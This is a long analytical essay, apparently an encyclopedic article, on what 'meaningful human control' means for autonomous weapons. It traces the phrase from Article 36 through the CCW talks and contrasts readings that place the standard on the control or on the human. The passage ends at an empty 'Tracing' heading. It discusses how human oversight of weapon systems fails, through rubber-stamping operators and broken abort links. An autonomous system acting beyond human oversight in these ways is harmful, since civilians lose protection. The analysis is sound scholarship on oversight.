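# Meaningful human control: what the word "meaningful" adds, and whether it describes the control or the human

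## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the origin of the phrase

Meaningful human control (MHC) is the requirement that people keep more than nominal control over the use of force, or over another kind of autonomous system. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it is still used. In *Autonomous weapons* (November 2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, urged states to preserve such control "over the use of force". Other writers use the phrase for civilian systems. Liu and Xu (2025), for example, apply it to self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and judicial assistance in *Human-controllable AI*.

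Almost no one in these debates objects to human control itself, but what "meaningful" adds to it is much less clear. The answer depends partly on what the weapons do and what the law requires of the people who use them.

### The weapons and the talks about them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Weapons that meet or nearly meet this definition have been in service for years. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can fire at an incoming missile faster than a sailor could decide to. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over a wide area until its sensors find something to hit, and nobody approves the particular target. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) discussed both in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*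 (2014), and suggested studying the Phalanx because it had caused so little alarm.

Governments discuss these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one objector can block a proposal. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue them. From 2024 the group worked on successive drafts of a "rolling text". It adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States and Russia, among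 others, opposed one. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

The group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), the usual term in UN talks, has changed slightly. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, defines it as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. In the September 2026 wording, the components need only be "operating together", and the combination must be capable of carrying out the same three tasks, with deadly effect, without its operator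 intervening.

The chair maintained that the new formula means the same as the old one. Aurel Sari doubts this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). In a network of sensors, processors and launchers, one node may spot the target, another confirm it and a third strike it. These roles may change with the circumstances, so nobody can be sure in advance which combination is the weapon system. If Sari is right, it is also harder to say what a person is supposed to control.

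Shortly before the adoption, the chair drew a further distinction, recorded in an automatic UN transcript. If the people planning an attack give a system a class of targets and the system works out which objects in that class to strike, the system still counts as a LAWS. He contrasted this with a group of targets that the planners have picked out themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. So the definition already depends on how specific the human choice was, before anyone asks whether it was a good one.

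The ICRC counts identifying, selecting and engaging targets among the "critical functions" of a weapon. Its longer list, which UNIDIR reproduces, is acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets, though most of the debate concerns selection and engagement. The term is meant to exclude other kinds of autonomy. A drone could take off, navigate and land by itself without being an AWS, as long as its crew chooses the targets and gives the command to fire.

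Older terms describe a person's place in the process of attack. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can step in to stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon runs and nobody can intervene. These terms leave out what the person knows or has time to consider, so someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on counts as "in the loop".

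### The law of attack

Most of the argument about human control leans on three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and other military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Sensors detect heat, shape or movement, which a weapon's designer uses as stand-ins for military objectives because a sensor cannot detect that status directly. The British disarmament group Article 36 discussed this problem in *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a memorandum of November 2013. A weapon that looks for the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine may also find a tractor, a lorry or a school bus. Better sensors would help with that, but they would help less with changes in an object's legal status. The same object may be a lawful target at one place and time but immune from attack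 elsewhere or an hour later, so somebody has to know what is going on around it.

The rule of proportionality forbids attackers to launch an attack they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. No fixed ratio defines what is excessive. In *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy, the campaign group Article 36 argued that nobody can explain at what point the harm becomes excessive, and that finding that point takes a moral judgement.

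The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful. The argument for keeping a person involved is partly about timing, because someone must still be following events and able to stop the attack.

This leaves open whether a machine could make the assessments, and the British Ministry of Defence had already argued that one might. In a 2011 doctrine note, which Article 36 quotes at length, the ministry described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry said that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" further, and that the attack would be "entirely legal" if the controlling system could be shown to have properly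 assessed the principles of IHL. It admitted that distinction and proportionality would be hard for a machine and would probably require some form of artificial intelligence, which it expected within 15 years, or by about 2026.

Article 36 thought this naive. Besides doubting the software, it argued that the rules of war get their force from people who could break them but repeatedly choose to comply. Customary law grows in the same way. A machine that cannot choose to break the rules adds nothing to this practice, however well it classifies targets. This argument is about how the law as a whole keeps its force, so a sceptic could accept it and still ask why every attack needs a human choice. The more modest point about changing circumstances applies directly to each attack, but a sufficiently capable machine would weaken it.

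States have since provisionally accepted a narrower point, in the rolling text of December 2025, that IHL places its obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, and "not on machines". This establishes who must answer for an attack, but not whether those people must also do the assessing.

### How the phrase began

Calls for human control are older than the phrase "meaningful human control", which UNIDIR credits Article 36 with coining. UNIDIR mentions the Berlin Statement of 2010, in which experts convened by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control warned of "the loss of human control" over lethal force and the conduct of war. It also mentions a 2012 US Department of Defense directive that used the words "human control".

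The group Article 36 takes its name from the article of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. It had called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 could not reconcile this promise with the 2011 doctrine note, which had described autonomous firing as a small technical step. It published *Killer Robots* on 23 April, during the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

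The paper argues that "human control" needs an adjective because nobody envisages a fully autonomous weapon for which no human has set any parameters. If setting some parameters counts as human control, every weapon is under human control and the minister's promise rules out nothing. A press release of the same day, *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight* (2013), gives the example of a system that a person orders to be deployed and that then selects and attacks individual targets on its own. One could call that human control, on what Article 36 called a "very open definition", but the group denied that it was meaningful.

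What would be? The paper sets out three requirements and leaves the list open:

- *Information.* The operator and those who plan the attack need to know enough about the target area, why a given object has come up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects in that setting.
- *Action.* A human operator must start the attack by a positive act.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the outcome.

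Article 36 asked for meaningful human control "over individual attacks", rather than over weapons or war. This qualification follows from the law. The legality of an attack depends on its circumstances, so a judgement made once at the start of a long mission may be out of date by the tenth strike. The paper allows that one attack may include several target objects, but it holds that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out several attacks that would each need a timely assessment of the target, the context and the likely effects. Whether control is meaningful therefore depends largely on where one attack ends and the next begins, which the paper does not specify.

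Seven months later the group took the phrase to Geneva in a memorandum to CCW delegates for a meeting on 14 and 15 November 2013. The memorandum made "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" the key question for the talks. The main example is the sensor-fused munition, a type of weapon that armies already had, such as the SMArt 155 artillery shell. A commander chooses an area and fires. The munition's sensors search that area for an object that matches a stored description, and the munition strikes the first match. The commander cannot control which object it strikes after launch.

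Article 36 did not condemn the shell. It found human control in how people program the target description, and in the size of the area and the length of time in which the weapon operates on its own. If the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander can be expected to know what else is there, weigh the risk to civilians and, if necessary, suspend or cancel the attack. This shell can't be cancelled in flight, so the commander has to weigh the risk before launch. The group feared that claims of better sensors would be used to justify ever larger areas and longer times.

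Masoud Zamani, in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), finds the original usage confusing because *Killer Robots* treats meaningful human control first as a commitment about attacks and then, in the next passage, as a threshold that defines a forbidden class of weapon. The complaint seems overstated, since Article 36 wanted both a positive duty to keep individual attacks under such control and a ban on systems that cannot satisfy that duty, and these are parts of one rule. Still, readers who met the phrase without reading *Killer Robots* had no way of knowing that.

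At the first CCW meeting of experts, in May 2014, a number of states welcomed meaningful human control as a basis for discussion, while others wanted more work on it. UNIDIR noticed that people were already dropping "over individual attacks" from the phrase, which left it unclear whether they meant control over attacks, critical functions or whole weapon systems.

In their introduction, Liu and Xu wrongly credit the concept to Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, citing a 2018 paper. Diplomats had been discussing it for more than four years by then. Later in the same chapter, Liu and Xu correctly trace the term to Article 36's 2013 report. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven contributed a theory of when control counts as meaningful.

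The 2013 memorandum also predicted that no state was likely to argue for releasing autonomous weapons with no human control whatsoever, and the prediction has held up well. According to the UN transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, but called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law and wanted each state to choose the forms and methods of that control. Since states agree so readily on "control", any standard has to come from the word "meaningful".

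*Killer Robots* gives two possible places to look for it. Article 36 observed that for existing weapons such as ship-mounted anti-missile guns, the argument for lawful use rests on the operator's understanding of how the sensors work and control over where and for how long they run. The first is a fact about a person, and the second is about what that person can bring about. Zamani remarks that training, which many proposals demand, is "a qualifier for the operator's competence rather than the system itself". Either can be present without the other, since a well-trained officer may operate a weapon that hardly responds to anything the officer does, or an inattentive officer may operate a responsive one.

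The word "meaningful" in MHC could set a standard for the control, for the human, or for both. On the control reading, the standard is how far the system and its effects answer to people. On the human reading, it is the attention, knowledge, deliberation and authority that the person contributes. Few writers on MHC discuss the grammar of the phrase, so these two labels are analytical and do not name rival schools.

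## What "meaningful" adds and what it can modify

### Control in name only

In its November 2013 memorandum, Article 36 used the example of a person who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on to explain what "meaningful" was supposed to exclude. This person has no other information, so an engineer could wire the light straight to the trigger without changing how the weapon behaves.

By 2016 the example had become one of two premises in *Key elements of meaningful human control*, a background paper that Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing partner, wrote for that April's CCW meeting of experts. One premise is that hardly anyone accepts a machine that applies force with no human control whatsoever. The other is that someone who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising human control in a substantive sense. Moyes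 concluded that people must keep some control and that it must be substantial, and he used "meaningful" for that threshold. Both premises describe cases that fall below the threshold, so they show that it requires more control than the button-presser has, but not how much more.

Other campaigners make the same distinction. Human Rights Watch (2018) told the GGE that states add qualifiers such as "meaningful", "effective" or "appropriate" to emphasise that control should not be "illusory". It considered "meaningful human control" the strongest wording but thought the shared principle mattered more. Project Ploughshares, in *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* (2024), takes the word to reflect broad agreement that people must do more than simply approve what an AI system suggests.

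Yeti Kakko's *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022) updates the button example. A person sits in front of a box with a screen and presses "yes" or "no" when a trained system occasionally suggests an action. Without a reason to doubt the system, the person will agree with it. Kakko calls this human control, but not meaningful human control.

Kakko differs slightly from Moyes, who denies that the button-presser has human control in any substantive sense. For Kakko, "meaningful" picks out the better members of a class, as "fresh" does with bread (stale bread is still bread), while for Moyes it is closer to "real" in "a real apology", where the other kind is hardly an apology. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes (2016) go furthest in this direction in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They often shorten "meaningful human control"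 to "human control" because they think "meaningful" mainly signals that states still have to define the concept together. If so, states could drop the adjective once they had agreed on a definition.

*Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on responsibility for autonomous weapons, asks why people call for "meaningful" control rather than simply control. It answers that they start to do so when they fear that an artificial agent has authority to decide where there is ethical or legal risk. That seems right as an account of when the word comes up. Nobody demands meaningful human control of a rifle, because the person using it has to select the target.

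Kakko also considers the objection that if the person at the box and an AI system each get one choice in a hundred wrong, accuracy gives no reason to keep the person. Kakko replies that somebody has to be legally and morally responsible for the remaining error, and a machine cannot be. This explains why a person must be there, but not why the person must also pay attention, since an army could name an inattentive officer as responsible. In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) describes a similar figure, a poorly trained, uninformed person who pushes a button whenever a red light goes on, as a rubber stamp and probably also "a legal and moral scapegoat".

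### Why not another adjective?

By 2016 critics were complaining that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes suspected that some of the complaints came from diplomats who disliked a formula that states had not thought of themselves. His main reply, in Article 36's paper, was that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would be just as vague until states worked out what the control is made of and how much of each ingredient an attack needs. Whichever adjective they chose would then take its content from that agreement.

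He still preferred "meaningful". He argued that it is broad and general, whereas "appropriate" depends on context. He also argued that it comes from an overarching principle, whereas "effective" and "sufficient" are about outcomes, and that it suggests human meaning rather than something administrative or technical. A year later, Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) called the phrase a "placeholder" and allowed that the choice of word has "certain subtle implications". "Sufficient" implies a minimal requirement, while "meaningful" arguably brings in wider concerns about dignity.

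These preferences are somewhat at odds with the claim that all the adjectives leave the same question open. If "effective" is about outcomes, a state could argue that a weapon that reliably hits lawful targets is under effective control even while its operator is asleep, but it would have more trouble arguing that the control is meaningful. So the words differ somewhat in content. But Moyes is right that an engineer couldn't work out from any of them what to build, or a commander what to check.

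For that, he proposed four key elements:

- *Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.* Users can expect the weapon to respond in certain ways. It is not prone to failure, and its designers have made sure that when it does fail it does not cause the outcomes they want to avoid. The people who use it in practice can understand how it works.
- *Accurate information for the user about the aim, the weapon and its surroundings.* The commander knows the aim of the attack and which consequences to avoid, what kinds of object the weapon will treat as targets, what sort of force it will apply, and which civilians and civilian objects are nearby.
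- *Timely human judgement and action, and a potential for timely intervention.* Someone weighs this information and chooses to activate the weapon before the information goes out of date. If the weapon will operate for a long time, someone may need to be able to stop it.
- *Accountability to a certain standard.* The commander answers for the attack, and the people who produce and maintain the technology or supply the information answer for their part.

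The main addition to Article 36's 2013 list of information, action and accountability is the technology. Engineers can design for predictability, reliability and transparency. Information and judgement belong to the person, and accountability concerns people and the organisations they work in.

The division is imperfect. A potential for intervention belongs to the same element as human judgement, but it depends on the machine, because a person cannot stop a weapon that has no means of being stopped. Predictability, too, is only partly a property of the technology. Moyes thought it depended more on how the technology interacts with its surroundings. If two environments are equally complex, a weapon that operates over a larger area or for a longer time is less predictable, so its commander has less control over it. But a large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on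 land.

Roff and Moyes give a slightly different version of the same elements. They insist that good technology cannot ensure human control by itself, since the user must also understand the outcome sought and the setting. But they allow that, for systems faster than people, "another system, process, or human" may intervene, and that "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Since no person can act in a picosecond, an automatic cut-out could, on their account, supply part of what makes human control meaningful.

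### Vagueness and a legal floor

The list of elements did not end the complaints. UNIDIR had already warned in 2014 that "meaningful" is "an inherently subjective concept", because people give different meanings to the same facts. According to Crootof, several states at the 2015 CCW meeting found the whole concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". She imagines three states that interpret it differently. State X thinks meaningful human control requires a person's informed approval of each action the weapon might take. State Y is satisfied if an operator can watch the weapon and veto its actions. State Z thinks the people who wrote the software have already exercised enough control. All three could vote for the same resolution while disagreeing about what it requires.

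Crootof agrees that the extremes are clear. A well-trained and informed person who monitors and approves everything the weapon does has meaningful control, and someone who merely rubber-stamps its decisions does not. Many cases in between are unclear. In cyber operations, for instance, attacks and defences move so fast that waiting for a person to approve each step would be dangerous, and it isn't obvious whether the standard should be lower there or whether such systems fail it.

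Crootof also doubts that lists of elements can remove the vagueness. She cites a list from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, which calls for informed and conscious decisions, sufficient information, and tested weapons in the hands of properly trained operators. States that accept this list will argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "properly" instead of "meaningful". Moyes's list has the same problem, since it calls for "accurate" information and accountability "to a certain standard". Crootof still thinks the change is productive, and it probably is, because evidence can at least inform a dispute about how much a commander must know about a village before an attack.

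Moyes wrote that each element has its own test of sufficiency, and he gave a case where he could not say what the result would be. A commander sends a weapon against the individual vehicles of a group. This may be reasonable if the group is in a bounded area that the commander knows about. As the vehicles spread over a wider area, the commander knows less about that area, and at some point no longer knows enough to make a legal judgement. Moyes thought that neither his elements nor existing law could identify that point.

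Crootof puts more trust in the law. She argues that IHL should serve as an "interpretive floor" for the phrase. Whatever else meaningful human control may come to require, every attack must still satisfy distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and no interpretation of the phrase may conflict with those rules or weaken their protection. Within that limit she welcomes the phrase because, for example, an operator with more control over an attack is more likely to be able to take precautions.

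The floor matters most in Crootof's criticism of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 proposed three minimum conditions. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to changes, someone must take an active mental part in the attack with enough time to deliberate, and there must be a way to abort quickly. Crootof objects that applying these conditions to every attack would make many existing weapons unlawful. As the CNAS paper had pointed out, soldiers have lacked perfect real-time awareness of the target area since at least the catapult, and nobody can call back a thrown rock. She imagines a commander choosing between a precision-guided munition and a bomber with a human pilot. The guided munition will often be better for both sides, because it keeps the attacker's troops at a distance and its accuracy reduces the force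 needed. She would reject outright a definition that led the commander to choose the bomber for the sake of human control, because she thinks it would cause more deaths.

So in Crootof's own examples, what she calls a floor does more to limit how much human control anyone may demand than to set a minimum. State Z can accept this floor and keep its position by claiming that its software complies with all three rules. Crootof's argument limits the damage a strict definition could do, but it does not show which of X, Y and Z is right.

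Article 36's paper raises another problem for her, although Moyes was not replying to her article. The legal rules apply to each "attack", and he feared that armies with more autonomous weapons would stretch that word to cover larger areas and longer periods, until one legal judgement covered a whole operation. He wanted meaningful human control partly to prevent this. If he is right, the law cannot give the phrase a fixed minimum meaning, because the protection the law provides depends on how much human control states already insist on.

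### The uses and costs of ambiguity

Crootof suspects the vagueness may be a strength. Diplomats speak of constructive ambiguity when they agree on words that each side can interpret in its own way, hoping to settle the details later. States agreed that everyone has a right to life, she notes, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. They would have had no text if they had waited to agree on those issues. Loose terms also suit new technology, since drafters can't foresee what engineers will build. And they let philosophers, engineers and activists join a discussion that a technical definition would leave to specialists.

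Weapons law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. UNIDIR observes that the treaties define neither idea, and concludes that meaningful human control might not need a precise definition either. Crootof expects that if states added the phrase to their tests for reviewing new weapons, their practice would gradually establish what it means.

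Her own example is not altogether encouraging. Campaigners argued that anti-personnel landmines were already unlawful because they are indiscriminate. The United States answered that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not unlawful as such. Both sides could appeal to the vague rule, but it did not settle the matter. The campaigners got their ban through a separate treaty in 1997, which the United States has never joined. Another weakness in the comparison is that the rule against indiscriminate weapons binds states, so they have to keep applying it, and practice builds up. As Liu and Xu note, meaningful human control is not yet part of IHL, and states can hardly refine a standard through practice before they have adopted it.

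The ambiguity also causes problems. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog acknowledged that the phrase had broad support but complained, in nearly the same words as Crootof, that nobody agreed on its meaning. It added that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armies operate. Kakko describes a "terminological deadlock" in which delegations' arguments about words hold back work on rules.

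Arthur Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, calls "meaningful" the "Achilles' heel" of the debate. For some who want a total ban, he writes, it implies a hand directly on the trigger, while for others an engineer who codes part of the targeting software has already exercised a degree of human control. He thinks the word has lost meaning as states have fought over it, and he would prefer "mindful" human control.

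Roff also came to worry about how people understood the phrase. According to Project Ploughshares, she later wrote that it had come to imply a degree of physical control that nobody expects over weapons in general. She feared that this led people to prefer older and more harmful systems just because a human pushes a button. Yet Article 36 had explained the phrase with the example of a person pushing a button to no purpose.

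Holland Michel acknowledges that the UN machinery works badly, but he treats the insistence on "meaningful human control" as a major part of the diplomatic failure. The CCW Review Conference of November 2026 gives him only limited support. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Magnus Løvold (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, so the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. The compromise is certainly ambiguous, and Løvold expects the instrument's undecided legal status to invite more delay. But the disputed word was "negotiate", and a government that refuses to negotiate rules at all is unlikely to change its mind if "meaningful" is replaced with a better adjective.

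### Which part must meet the standard?

The complaints so far concern how high the standard is. There is also a question about what the standard applies to.

In "meaningful human control", the adjective "human" tells us whose control it is, and "meaningful" modifies "human control" as a unit. It does not describe the human directly, as "attentive" does in "an attentive operator". But a failure in any part of human control can stop it from being meaningful. Similarly, a swimming pool's rules might require "adequate parental supervision". A parent who is asleep does not provide it, and neither does one who watches intently from behind a locked gate. The grammar does not show which of these failures whoever wrote the rules had in mind.

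Liu and Xu are among the few who say explicitly what "meaningful" modifies. They write that it modifies "control" and stresses that the control must be effective. Elsewhere in the chapter, they apply this to an AI system that helps doctors with diagnosis. If a doctor disputes the system's conclusion, there must be a way to change it, and the change must take effect. A design in which the algorithm overrules the doctor undermines the core of meaningful human control. But they also require that people understand how the system reaches its decisions, which places a demand on the doctor as well as the software, even though they say the adjective modifies "control".

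The clearest evidence that diplomats left the matter open is a list in the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018), from the meeting of April 2018. The chair had collected terms for further discussion and set them out in columns, so that a reader could build a phrase by taking one entry from each. The entries, in alphabetical order, are:

| Place in the phrase | Choices |
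|---|---|
| Verb | ensuring, exerting, maintaining, preserving |
| Qualifier | appropriate, meaningful, minimum indispensable extent of, minimum level of, substantive, sufficient |
| Fixed word | human |
| Noun | control, decision, involvement, judgment, participation, responsibility, supervision, validation |

Combining the four verbs, six qualifiers and eight nouns with the one fixed word, "human", gives 192 possible phrases (4 × 6 × 8), and the chair described the list as non-exhaustive.

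In all 192 phrases, the qualifier comes before "human" and the noun, but what it requires depends on the noun. A judgment is something a person does, and a sufficient human judgment is presumably well-informed and careful, whether or not any machine responds to it. Control is a relation between a person and a system, so it can fail because of either one. Responsibility may be only a fact about who will answer for what happened. Among the qualifiers, "minimum level of" suggests a quantity, while "meaningful" and "substantive" suggest a quality. The 2025 rolling text applies a single qualifier to two of the nouns in "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

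Elsewhere in the summary, "meaningful" modifies "decisions" instead. Some delegates wanted human control to allow a person "to make meaningful decisions" that comply with IHL, or to disengage the system if necessary. Others described control over the use of a weapon in two steps, as the ability to understand the situation and the option to intervene. Neither group presented this as a point about grammar, but both described the person's part and the machine's part separately. The control reading and the human reading divide in the same place. Each has its own test, and a third reading combines them.

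On the *control reading*, the system and its effects must respond to people, and the test is what would happen if a person decided one way or the other. The best-known theory of this kind sets conditions of tracking and tracing, which require in part that the whole system respond to the relevant human reasons.

On the *human reading*, the person must make a proper contribution, and the test is how the person reached the decision.

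On the *joint reading*, both conditions must hold in the same attack, and they must be connected, so that the judgement a person has properly formed also controls the weapon. A well-informed analyst with no say and an uninformed colleague with a working switch would not meet this requirement. Article 36 came close to this reading in 2017 when it described control as "the mechanism by which human judgement is transmitted" into the working of a technology. On that description, the judgement and the mechanism are each of little use without the other.

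### Eight seconds to veto a strike

An invented case shows where the readings differ. A loitering munition circles over a road and selects a lorry carrying farm workers. Its operator gets a picture of the lorry and eight seconds to respond. The strike goes ahead if the operator presses "approve" or does nothing, and is called off if the operator presses "abort".

In version A, the operator knows the area and has been watching the road. The operator sees the farm workers and presses "abort" after three seconds, but the abort link has failed and the munition hits the lorry.

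In version B, the link works. The operator has approved every target this week the moment it appeared, and does the same with this one. The munition hits the lorry.

On the control reading, A fails, because nothing the operator did could affect the strike. B passes, at least if the test is only whether the munition would have obeyed. (A theorist of tracking could object. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), a paper on how to design for the tracking condition, it is the "human-AI system" that must respond to moral reasons. That system includes the operator, and in B it did not respond to the farm workers at all.)

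On the human reading, the verdicts are reversed. The operator in A had ample knowledge, attention and authority, and made the right decision. The operator in B contributed none of the knowledge or attention. B is the fire-button example with a better machine, and Holland Michel has this kind of case in mind when he says that meaningful control can't just mean "having a kill-switch that you'll never touch". But he also wants to keep the idea of control, so he would hardly be satisfied with A.

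Both versions fail the joint reading. The chance of stopping an unlawful strike is *n* × *w*, where *n* is the chance that the operator notices an unlawful target and presses "abort" in time, and *w* is the chance that the signal gets through and the munition obeys, assuming the two are independent. Because *w* is zero in version A and *n* is zero in version B, the product is zero in both, and the farm workers have no more protection than they would with no operator. Only *w* matters on the control reading and only *n* on the human reading, so a system can satisfy either one without being able to stop any unlawful strike.

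*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) reaches a similar result without adding two standards together. It estimates how meaningful a person's involvement is, on the premise that meaningful human control requires the person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. On that premise A and B both look bad, because in each version the munition does what it would have done alone. But a careful operator who checks every target and finds the machine right each time will leave the same record of approvals as the operator in B. To tell them apart, a supervisor would have to find out what each would have done about a wrong target, perhaps by slipping a false one into a training exercise.

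The two failures also need different remedies. Suppose the designers change the default, so that the munition attacks only if it receives an approval within eight seconds and otherwise flies on. In version A, the broken link would then have prevented the attack on the lorry. Moyes included this sort of safe failure under reliability, and the change also meets Article 36's 2013 demand that a human start each attack by a positive act. But it would not help in version B, where the operator would have approved the attack as promptly as ever.

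Article 36's 2017 guidance for weapon reviews covers part of both problems. Reviewers should consider whether a commander can deactivate the system or change its settings once it is running. Testing this properly would have exposed the faulty link. They should also consider whether the system reports enough for an informed judgement. But a reviewer can only establish that the information will reach the screen, and the operator in B already had a good picture of the lorry.

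The operator in B may not be entirely to blame. If the system presents hundreds of targets a day, eight seconds may not be enough for anyone to check each one, and the inattention is then partly a product of the design. The paper that presents the model similarly notes that people sometimes have to decide entirely on automated inputs that they cannot evaluate independently. Such an operator could stay alert for the full eight seconds and still add nothing to the decision.

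The joint reading is more demanding than either of the others, so Crootof's objection to idealised control applies most strongly to it. The joint reading need not always require a working abort link, which would rule out every shell and every thrown rock. With the sensor-fused shell, the commander exercises judgement by choosing the area and deciding to fire, and if the commander knows what is in the area, both conditions can be met before launch. The joint reading also does not guarantee that someone will be liable when things go wrong. Crootof describes a trained and informed operator who deploys a well-tested weapon that then does something unforeseen and seriously violates IHL. Under international criminal law as she describes it, nobody is criminally liable because nobody acted wilfully.

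It also does not set the threshold. Suppose the operator catches nine unlawful targets in ten and the link works 99 times in 100. Then *n* × *w* is 0.891, and about 11 in every 100 unlawful strikes still go ahead. A perfect link would reduce that only to 10, so most of the possible improvement would have to come from the operator. States would still have to decide whether 10 is few enough for the control to count as meaningful.

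## The view that "meaningful" describes the control

The simplest argument for applying the standard to the control is that a watchful operator cannot prevent harm if the control fails. In the eight-second case, the operator could not save the farm workers because the abort link failed. Engineers can also design a weapon to respond to people and test whether it does. The standard also suits machines that act faster than people, because people can decide in advance what the machine will respond to.

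UNIDIR seems to have taken "meaningful" to describe the control in 2014, when it wrote that the word emphasises "the quality of control". *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes this remark and tries to explain what the quality is. The paper does not discuss which word "meaningful" modifies, and one of its two conditions for meaningful human control is about what people understand. But both conditions concern how a system's behaviour relates to people, and neither requires anyone to be watching when a weapon fires.

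### Guidance control

The theory starts from the philosophy of free will, where philosophers ask how much control people need over their actions to be responsible for them. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza answered that people need "guidance control". A person has guidance control over an action if the mechanism that produces the decision responds to reasons and is the person's own.

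A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of situations, it would register a strong reason to act differently and lead the person to act on it. An agoraphobic may see that somebody in the street needs help, and that helping would be safe, but still be unable to go out. The phobia prevents the person from acting on that reason, so the person lacks the control that responsibility requires. The test concerns what the mechanism would do in other situations, including ones the person could not bring about.

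The mechanism is a person's own only if they have taken responsibility for it. This means seeing, on good evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those decisions. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the coin is random and cannot blame it afterwards. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons perfectly well, but the reasons belong to somebody else.

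Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism to include the operators, the interfaces, the software and the weapon. They appeal to philosophers who hold that human minds extend into tools, though the step seems reasonable even without that claim. If a commander relies on a targeting system to carry out a strike, we can reasonably ask whether the whole arrangement would have acted differently had there been a good reason to. Since guidance control does not depend on some special human power at the moment of action, people can hand part of a decision to a machine and still be responsible for it.

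### Tracking

To explain what it means for a machine to respond to reasons, they borrow from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) gives a military example of the problem that Nozick's account addresses. A soldier in a tank is aiming at a building. A surveillance feed that has always been reliable shows people walking in front of the building. In fact, the enemy has hijacked the feed and faked the people to stop the soldier from firing. By coincidence, real civilians are walking past at the same moment. The soldier's belief that civilians are there is well supported, but it is true only by luck.

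Nozick's account requires, besides a true belief, that two conditionals hold:

- If there were no civilians there, the soldier would not believe that there were.
- If there were civilians there, the soldier would believe that there were.

The first conditional fails because the fake feed would show people even if the street were empty. When both conditionals hold, the belief tracks the fact, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

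Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this test twice. The system has to track the facts, such as whether children are present at the target, and it has to track people's reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the facts gave them a reason to call off the attack. Their *tracking condition* requires a system under meaningful human control to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of software and hardware separate the person from the effect.

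A good test score does not show that a system meets this condition. For example, an image classifier learned to separate photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies and classified new pictures correctly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the classifier was responding to the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A targeting system with the same fault could pass every trial in one region and fail in another.

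### Tracing

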